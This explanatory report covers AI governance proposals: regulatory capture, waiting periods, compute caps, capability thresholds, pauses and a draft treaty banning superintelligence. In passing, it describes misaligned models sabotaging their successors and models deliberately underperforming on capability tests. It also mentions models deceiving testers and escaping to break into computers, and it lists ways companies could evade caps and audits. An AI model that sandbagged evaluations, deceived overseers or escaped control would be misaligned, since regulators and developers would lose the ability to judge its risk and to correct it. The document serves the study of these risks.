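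Agencies can also seek out people who disagree with the industry. In a study of the Department of Transportation, Yackee found that comments from state and local officials could act as a counterweight to business. Consumer representatives have also helped in some cases, if they had expertise and a clear purpose. The comments that Tran and colleagues analyzed suggest that AI regulators would have plenty of evidence from outside the industry, since universities and civil society groups already supply more than companies do. Getting officials to act on it is harder. A study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues cite, found that agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment.

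For AI, Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research independently of the companies, and requiring more transparency. Birhane and colleagues add lessons from tobacco control, such as binding rules for meetings between officials and companies. They concede that campaigners against tobacco, oil and drug companies have often fallen short.

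Most of this evidence comes from case studies, many by researchers who were looking for defenses that worked. The case studies show that some agencies resist capture better than others, but not how much any single safeguard contributes. No one has tested these safeguards on AI regulators, because the few that exist are too new.

Some of the safeguards against capture would also make regulatory lag worse. Courts can strike down a rule that has no basis except an industry's wishes, and a White House office that reviews the costs and benefits of regulations can send one back. Both reviews take time, and a company can use them to delay a rule it dislikes. In-house experts and published test results don't cause this delay, and they help against rules that exclude rivals as well as rules that do too little. The slower checks are worth the wait for something like a licensing system, where a mistake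 could lock out competitors for years. It makes little sense to delay an order to disconnect a model that is already breaking into other people's computers, since a court can review the order the following week.

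## What would a slowdown or pause achieve?

Many AI safeguards take time to build, and some people want to slow AI development to provide that time. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the best-known early proposal, an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If that couldn't happen quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No leading company paused, and Musk founded his own AI company the same year.

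The signatories wanted labs and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, but even many people who feared AI doubted that this would help. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate among such people later that year, in which nobody would defend a simple six-month pause. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big models anyway. In April 2023, Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't start for some time, so the pause might have delayed very little.

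### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei also thought a pause made little sense in 2023. In his September 2026 essay, he writes that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so using them to study the risks of later models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could do both, and companies had real failures to learn from, such as the Hugging Face breach. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend it on alignment.

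His argument applies better to research than to government. Governments didn't need an advanced model to hire inspectors or decide how companies should report incidents. But they could do those things without a pause, as Britain did when it founded its testing institute that November.

Amodei's September plan has three steps, not strictly in order: embedded evaluators, cooperation among companies in democratic countries, and international coordination. The second would include common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress".

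In his November essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from it, and he believed companies could build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, it would stop. He proposed a law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
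2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, test frontier models.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
4. A significantly more capable model can't help improve later models until a waiting period has passed. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. The government limits the pace of frontier development more generally.

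Amodei favors blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Under his proposal, the government could stop a release, a training run or internal use, but only through a defined process that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, states should also be free to go further in most areas, and obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

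Anthropic also took two steps by itself. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. It has delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, puts that delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, and gives better security as the reason. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This suggests investors didn't expect the measures to cost much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

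### Waiting periods

A waiting period starts when a company finishes training a model that is significantly more capable than its earlier ones. The company can test and sell the new model, but until the period ends, its researchers have to use older models to write training code, generate data and plan experiments for the next one. This reduces how much each model helps build its successor, without affecting ordinary customers.

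*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests a much longer period of about nine months. Companies now use their best models internally before releasing them. Under this proposal, the public would usually get a model before it helped to build anything. Outsiders would have time to find faults, and a misaligned model's first chance to sabotage its successor would come much later.

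A company could evade a waiting period by splitting one big upgrade into ten small ones, none significantly better than the last. If the rule exempted safety research, the company could relabel other work to qualify. It could also run the new model on computers the auditors don't know about. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a waiting period requires verified records of how a company uses its computing power.

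Simple mathematics shows when a waiting period matters most. Suppose a company's rate of progress is proportional to the ability of the best model its researchers may use. Let C(t) be the ability of the newest model at time t, and L the length of the waiting period. Researchers at time t use a model from time t − L, so dC/dt = kC(t − L), where k is a constant. Ability then grows exponentially at a rate r, where r = ke^(−rL). The table shows how long ability takes to double.

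| No waiting period | 14 days | 75 days | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.3 months | 7.5 months | 10.7 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2.2 months | 4.3 months |

A 75-day wait lengthens a six-month doubling time by about 25%, but makes a one-month doubling time more than twice as long. The effect is therefore largest when AI is improving itself fastest, which is also when people would most want to slow it down. People who doubt that such acceleration will happen would expect the rule to cause little delay, so they can accept it too. The calculation ignores progress from human work and from additional computing power, so the real effect would be smaller.

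### Caps on computing power

A cap limits how much of a company's computing power goes into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how a company could prove that it was complying. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and how many chip-hours it took. It would then classify the jobs, counting any that make models even slightly more capable as capabilities research, including those that also help safety. It would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

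In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share spent on serving customers from 19% to 51%. It keeps earning money from chips that would otherwise have sped up the race.

The obvious way to cheat is to disguise capabilities research as safety research. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety computing, so a company that hid capabilities research there would be paying for work that also benefited its rivals. But companies would also keep their most secret methods out of that work, which could make the safety research less relevant to their best models. A company could also cheat by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its model, or by training on its customers' conversations. The group would forbid both.

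A percentage cap also becomes looser as a company buys more chips. If its total computing power triples, 15% of the new total is 45% of the old one. A limit fixed at some share of 2026 levels would avoid this.

Researchers disagree about how much a cap would slow progress. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post, estimates that a company with a tenth of the computing power for research would take about six times as long to go through the period of rapid self-improvement (80% confidence interval 3.5 to 8). According to a simple model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth of the time horizon that METR measures. That model assumes AI can't keep accelerating through better software alone, which is one of the main points of disagreement.

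Peter Barnett is less optimistic in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett examined 36 pretraining improvements that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek had used, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow such discoveries dramatically. This doesn't quite contradict the other estimates, because a company under a cap could still make any particular discovery that needs little computing power, but it could run fewer experiments at once.

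### Capability thresholds

A threshold applies only if a model turns out to be dangerous. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. A company or regulator names that ability as a "tripwire" in advance and tests models for it. If a model has it, the company must add stronger safeguards before continuing. In stricter versions, the company must write a safety case, an argument that the model won't cause serious harm or escape control, and outside auditors must accept it.

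IFP recommended thresholds in an August 2026 report, partly because people with different forecasts might agree on them. If someone expects automation to speed up AI research only slightly, they lose little by accepting a rule that takes effect only if the speedup is large. IFP also wants companies above a threshold to move people and computing power into safety research and useful applications, so that slowing one activity needn't slow innovation as a whole.

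The AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk the best tool in principle and the hardest to apply. In its example, racing at full speed would bring a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly, and regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. For three companies over 18 months, that is roughly a 1% chance per company per month (1 − 0.99^54 is about 42%). The FAA, by comparison, allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group chose its numbers only to illustrate the method, but even supporters of a risk limit are considering one far looser than aviation's.

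In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) thinks companies shouldn't rely on safety cases yet. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a sufficiently capable model, so auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects something close to regulatory capture, with companies carrying on as before but with official approval. Auditors might also favor one company over another, which is harder to do with a plain limit on computing power.

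Companies could also train a model to do badly on the tests. Auditors might catch this by training a copy of the model on similar tasks to see what it can really do. A threshold based on training compute, like the one in Europe's AI Act, doesn't depend on tests, but it is a poor guide to danger. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that some kinds of training improve a model much more than others for the same computing power.

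Westover's objection about timing is harder to answer. Under a threshold, a company stops only when it is close to danger, and it may be less able to stop than it expects. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model that the company had trained but never released. Lifland, who works with Westover, still wants the government to be able to block a model, because otherwise the company would decide.

### A halt to training

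A halt is the simplest measure to verify. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, so that any training would be a violation. Companies could still prepare by generating large amounts of training data beforehand, and human researchers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. The group sees a halt mainly as a stopgap until officials can set up something more precise.

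Anthropic's six-week delay is much milder. It postpones only one pretraining run, and the company's researchers can keep working on better methods in the meantime.

### How much time the proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of several of these measures with its own forecasting model.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
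| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Very rapid self-improvement | About a year |

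The estimates for the 60 to 90 day period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland admits is generous. The cap also starts in January 2027. The 14-day figures assume that the company keeps waiting throughout rapid self-improvement. Lifland's figures are medians of very wide distributions, and he thinks the one for the training delay is slightly too low. Members of the same group acknowledged that they recently underestimated the pace of progress, and nobody has observed the milestones they are forecasting. The ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers, because a measure that leaves most research untouched can hardly cause much delay.

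Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. By these estimates, the waiting period he wants written into law would provide a few months. Most of the rest would have to come from his fifth principle, which is the vaguest of the five.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the offers absurdly small. After the September essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and said Amodei wanted to slow to about 50. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he revises the slower speed to 85. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. He calls that optimistic because it assumes no progress during each wait. The AI Futures Project's estimates of two and four weeks suggest that 84 days is indeed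 optimistic.

Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer waiting period unless its competitors have to do the same. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. Someone who shares his view of the danger would find that hard to dispute. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risk very small, and that a company that falls behind loses its influence over everyone else. They disagree more about how likely Anthropic is to cause a disaster than about the value of 14 days.

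A 14-day waiting period would be a trivial delay, but it could give outside testers time to finish an initial check of a model before the model starts work on its successor. METR, for example, typically needs at least one or two weeks to test a model. The company would have to give testers access on the first day and act on what they found.

### What delay costs

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that safety depends on progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to restrain AI development when necessary. If companies need more time than they have to make the next generation of AI safe, and nobody can slow them down, better research alone won't be enough.

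A company can slow down by itself in two ways. It can use a lead over its rivals to work on safety, but only for as long as the lead lasts. Or it can drop out of the race and keep publishing safety research. Larger delays require several companies or countries to slow down together. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about this, though less so within one country than between countries. Within a country, a regulator can approve or reject a company's plans without building any AI itself, much as the FAA certifies planes without making them. He worries more about schemes that put all advanced AI into a single project, because whoever controlled it might become too powerful.

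He also takes the harm of delay seriously. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive, and a safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. On the very generous assumption that it could prevent all of them from its first day, a two-month delay would mean 10 million more deaths. Advanced AI might also reduce other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith puts the chance that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe at roughly 0.1% a year.

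So a year's delay has to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight we give future generations. Carlsmith thinks the first few years would easily do this. Later years might not, once researchers had made the easier discoveries. Nick Bostrom, whose analysis counts only the interests of people alive today, favors a delay of at most a few years. He assumes a yearly death risk of 2.5%, which Carlsmith considers too high.

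By this way of counting, even if the chance of catastrophe were 99%, waiting would make sense only while the chance kept falling fast enough. People who would delay AI until somebody proves it safe, or who would pause over a 1% risk without asking whether another year would reduce it, therefore overlook how fast the risk would fall. So do people who list the diseases AI could cure without estimating how much safer a delay would make it. Amodei's waiting period would need to lower the risk by only about an eighth of a percentage point to justify a two-month delay, even on the generous assumption that AI would otherwise end all death at once.

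### What happens when the brakes come off

Progress could jump after a pause because chips would keep getting better and more numerous during it. When the pause ended, companies could train far more powerful models at once instead of improving them gradually, so they would have fewer chances to discover problems in weaker models. Participants in the 2023 debate called this "compute overhang".

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, such a jump can happen only if the restriction ends suddenly or companies get around it, and only if progress can then return to roughly where it would have been without the restriction. A gradual end would therefore avoid much of the problem. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or taxes that officials can raise and lower, rather than an absolute pause.

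The four tools differ greatly in how much computing power they store up. A waiting period stores up little because training continues. A halt stores up the most, and a cap could too, since a company could move its chips from serving customers back to research almost as soon as the cap ended.

Another worry is that less careful developers will keep going while others stop. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose predicted that the least careful researchers would move to countries without a pause, and that illegal labs would rent computing power abroad. Voluntary slowdowns have a similar problem, because the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to join. A law that covers every company in a country solves much of this within its borders. Development in other countries is a harder problem, although Parrack (2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*) thinks the United States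 has some room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

Restrictions on computing power alone also weaken over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, someone who evaded the restrictions with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and someone with a hundredth would take about four and a half. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, so catching up with a tenth of the computing power could take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. A pause would probably also slow the research that makes AI more efficient, but AI that does research could speed it up.

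A pause might also never end. Matthew Barnett's essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* acknowledges that an endless pause would leave more time for research and deliberation, but Barnett thinks the danger of one is a strong argument against most kinds of pause. In the 2023 debate he pointed to nuclear power, where rules became so strict that American companies built hardly any new plants for decades. Astral Codex Ten estimated that without AI, humanity had at least a 50% chance of destroying itself or declining badly over the next century, compared with about a 20% chance of AI destroying the world. These are guesses, but they explain why someone who fears AI might also fear a permanent ban.

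The more likely failure may be that a pause ends too soon. A new president could cancel the restrictions, a rival might start to catch up, or companies might complain about lost revenue. Belrose expected the decision about when to end it to become a culture war that had little to do with the state of safety research. A fixed end date makes a permanent pause less likely, but the date may arrive before anyone has solved the safety problem. If the pause instead lasts until companies meet some safety standard, they may never meet it, or they may persuade the regulator to lower it. A temporary law that Congress has to renew would at least force a public decision.

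Carlsmith prefers continuing restraint to a single big pause. Companies would have to meet a standard before each new stage, and regulators could adjust that standard if rivals were catching up. This is close to what supporters of a slowdown now want. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sees the appeal of choosing a speed instead of stopping and restarting, but complains that nobody has agreed on what that means in practice. This lack of agreement lets opponents attack proposals that no supporter has made, and it also lets supporters promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

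### What anyone could learn in the time

Alignment research is the main proposed use of a slowdown or pause, and much depends on whether AI can do it. Human researchers are scarce and slow, so Carlsmith wants large numbers of AI researchers to do most of the work. IFP describes an Anthropic experiment in which AI models spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. But that problem had a score to improve. METR asked models to design evaluations, a task with no such score, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

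This makes a slowdown hard to time. If it comes too early, the models aren't good enough to help much, and if it comes too late, they may be dangerous enough to sabotage the research. The AI Futures Project would slow down aggressively once a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members disagree about whether to slow down that much already, but they all want a moderate trial now so that governments and companies learn how to slow down before they have to.

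Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a ban, would instead use the time to make humans more intelligent and then have them solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains. Running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer could eventually be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on that.

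A slowdown of a few months would do more for security and testing than for such ambitious projects. It would also give legislators very little time. A 15% cap might provide a full year, but California needed about that long to get its disclosure law, SB 53, from a bill to a law in force. A government would have to start drafting before the slowdown began, or use the slowdown to enforce rules it had already written.

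METR believes AI explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence. Anthropic's 14-day experiment could fairly soon show how much the newest model adds. Embedded evaluators could estimate this if the company compared its researchers' work during each waiting period with their work just after it. Two weeks is short, and researchers might save their hardest tasks for later, so a clear answer would take several models. A large difference would suggest that a 60- to 90-day wait could slow the company considerably. If there were hardly any difference, lawmakers would have a good reason to prefer a cap on computing power.

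## What would it take to stop AGI development?

Supporters of a ban think that a slowdown of months, or even a few years, would be far too short. They include Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk since the early 2000s. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Developers train a model by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing its goals into it directly. Nobody can yet read those numbers to learn what the model's goals are, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. If a system far more capable than people turned out to have the wrong goal, people might not get a second chance to build it correctly.

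In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares developing superintelligence with the first atomic bomb test. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that AI scientists can't offer the same reassurance about superintelligence, and that several of the most eminent say the opposite.

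You don't have to be as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares to support a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a ban, since governments regulate nuclear plants strictly over much smaller risks. That is a good reason to look for a workable ban, but it doesn't show that there is one.

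### What each proposal would forbid

The 2025 statement on superintelligence is the broadest call for a ban and the least detailed. Its signers include Browne, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls on the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate a treaty. Browne wants Britain to go first. The MIRI team has written a complete draft treaty. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

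| Proposal | What it would forbid | When the ban would end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | After broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support |
| Miotti | Developing superintelligence anywhere | No condition given |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | After alignment researchers have had years of proven success, among other conditions; possibly decades |
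| Sanders and Casar | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Never, though a separate pause on other advanced AI would end once a new agency had rules in place |

Despite its title, the Sanders-Casar bill would ban AGI as well as superintelligence, because its definition includes systems that only match people, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A regulator could plausibly decide that the best models of late 2026 already qualify, and the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any that did.

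The bill comes closest to banning recursive self-improvement where it bans what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a model's ability to modify its own functions, deceive humans, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A model that writes training code for its successor isn't clearly modifying itself, so the most worrying kind of self-improvement might escape the ban. A strict reading could also outlaw models already on sale, because they sometimes deceive people in tests.

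Under the bill, people who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. But it was unlikely to pass a Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban.

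A second bill, from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop the construction of new AI data centers, but companies could keep training models in existing ones. The bill's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes the 2025 statement in support.

### A limit on training

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work, and it could act much faster than any legislature. If delay was dangerous, its director could change the limits immediately, and the change would last 30 days unless the council extended it.

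The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of California's. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the treaty's limit to train its V3 model. Companies could keep running the models they had but couldn't use more than 10^23 operations to train them further. For a new run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone could do smaller runs freely.

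Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Inspectors can at least count chips and measure how long they run.

The draft focuses on training and leaves the use of old models largely alone, because in 2025 existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up AI research by much. That assumption is already out of date. By October 2026, METR believed that AI was the main reason Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast. If a company could keep running such models, it could use them to keep looking for better training methods. The drafters foresaw this problem and warned that governments would then have to control how people use models too, which would require more invasive monitoring. A treaty signed now would have to include those controls or make companies retire their best models.

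### Finding the chips

The draft requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the training limit, and how hard it would be to find them.

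| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How easy it is to find | When authorities would register it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Hard below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Very hard | Year 2 |

Large data centers are easy to find because they use as much electricity as a small city and need big transmission lines. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to track the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. A government could try to disguise a data center as another facility that uses a lot of power, such as an aluminum smelter, so inspectors might have to visit those facilities too.

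A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is more worrying, since it could reach the limit in 12 days. But the limit is deliberately low, and the same cluster would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply. The draft treaty is inconsistent about when countries must declare the smallest clusters, though these are the least urgent. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster, but the drafters' timetable leaves the smallest until the second year.

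New chips are easier to track than those already in use. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of those chips, so inspectors could follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data center. Taiwan couldn't easily sign a treaty alongside China, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections under a special arrangement, which the drafters suggest copying. Some of the chips already in use have been sold on black markets. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025.

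Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to check what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to compare the results. They could also require slow cables between chips, which are fast enough for running a finished model but too slow for training a large one. Limiting cable speed is becoming less reliable because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate answers for grading, which looks much like ordinary use. Chips that could securely report their own activity would help, but the drafters expect developing them to take two to five years. Until then, any chips that inspectors can't check would have to stay off.

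The draft would allow lighter inspections of military and intelligence data centers. Governments would probably insist on this, but those sites are also where a government would be most likely to hide a secret project.

### Better algorithms and a ban on research

Better algorithms would weaken the treaty's training limit, as they would a pause. Scher and colleagues use a rate close to Carlsmith's, with the computing power needed for a given level of ability falling to a third each year. After t years, a legal run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 3^t times as many operations today. That is 9 times as many after two years and 100 times as many, or 10^26, after a little more than four. Work that now requires 16 chips would require less than one after three years, so inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

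Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

This is why the treaty would also ban research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, could continue. Even an imperfect ban could help. If it cut the yearly improvement from a factor of three to 20%, the limit would weaken as much in about 25 years as it otherwise would in four.

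The restrictions on research would be the hardest part of the treaty to verify. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only a few hundred are essential. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in their former companies. A big secret project would need many of these people, and someone might report it, especially since the treaty offers whistleblowers asylum. But a few researchers working on a new idea with ordinary computers could easily go unnoticed, and they might find something that makes the chip limits useless.

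Banning the publication of research would also raise a constitutional question in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a ban violates freedom of speech.

### Inspections, force and withdrawal

If a country suspects another of cheating, it can ask for a "challenge inspection", and the inspectors must get access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve the inspection by consensus. Since the United States and China are both on the council, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Inspections are harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, because they go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop them. Even so, no country requested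 a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The two governments would also rely on their own spies and satellites, and a refusal to allow an inspection would look suspicious. In response, the draft allows sanctions and visa bans first, then sabotage by hacking and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft cites the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

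But Iran had no nuclear weapons. A threat by the United States or China to bomb the other's data centers would be hard to believe, and extremely dangerous if believed. Force is a more realistic threat against a smaller country that refuses to join.

A country could leave the treaty after a year's notice, but first it would have to hand over or disable its AI chips and chipmaking equipment. A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to do that. The drafters mention stronger options, such as letting the United States and China install switches that could permanently shut down each other's chips. Such switches would make leaving much harder, but each country would have to trust the other not to use its switch in an unrelated dispute.

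### China and the American lead

An American ban without a treaty would leave Chinese companies free to continue. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Parrack's estimate that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power suggests a more comfortable lead, but computing power is closer to a measure of who can train the next models, while the six-month figure is the gap between existing ones. Neither lead would allow the United States to pause for decades.

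Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so some agreement with China is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland's group has also proposed a verified US-China slowdown as an alternative to a ban. A co-author of the proposal told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the slowdown would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

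Export controls could lengthen the American lead. Chinese companies had been using foreign data centers to rent chips they weren't allowed to import, and in November 2026 the United States began requiring licenses for many of those chips. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely lost access to the rented chips.

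The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces chip export controls partly to the idea that governments can control AI by restricting hardware, an idea that first became popular among people worried about alignment. MIRI's treaty relies on the same idea, but the two policies can conflict. Export controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, inspectors can no longer track most of the world's AI chips by watching a few companies in friendly countries.

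Chinese official sources have become more worried about AI. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

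Safety standards aren't a ban. In 2017, China published a national plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of a race to that plan and argues that those fears may rest on misconceptions about China's goals. The Qiushi essay is some evidence for that view, but the best test of China's intentions would be a concrete offer from the United States.

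The first offer could be small, such as the AI hotlines between American and Chinese officials that Scher and colleagues suggest. If a model escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese computers, a call could keep China from mistaking the accident for an attack. But each side would choose what to report, so a hotline wouldn't expose a secret training run.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the week Sanders and Casar released their bill. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban on superintelligence with Xi, and Representative Ro Khanna wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". The same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call.

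Other governments made three proposals in November:

- On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, but the United States, China, Google and Meta were not. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).
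- On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight.
- On November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. It would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

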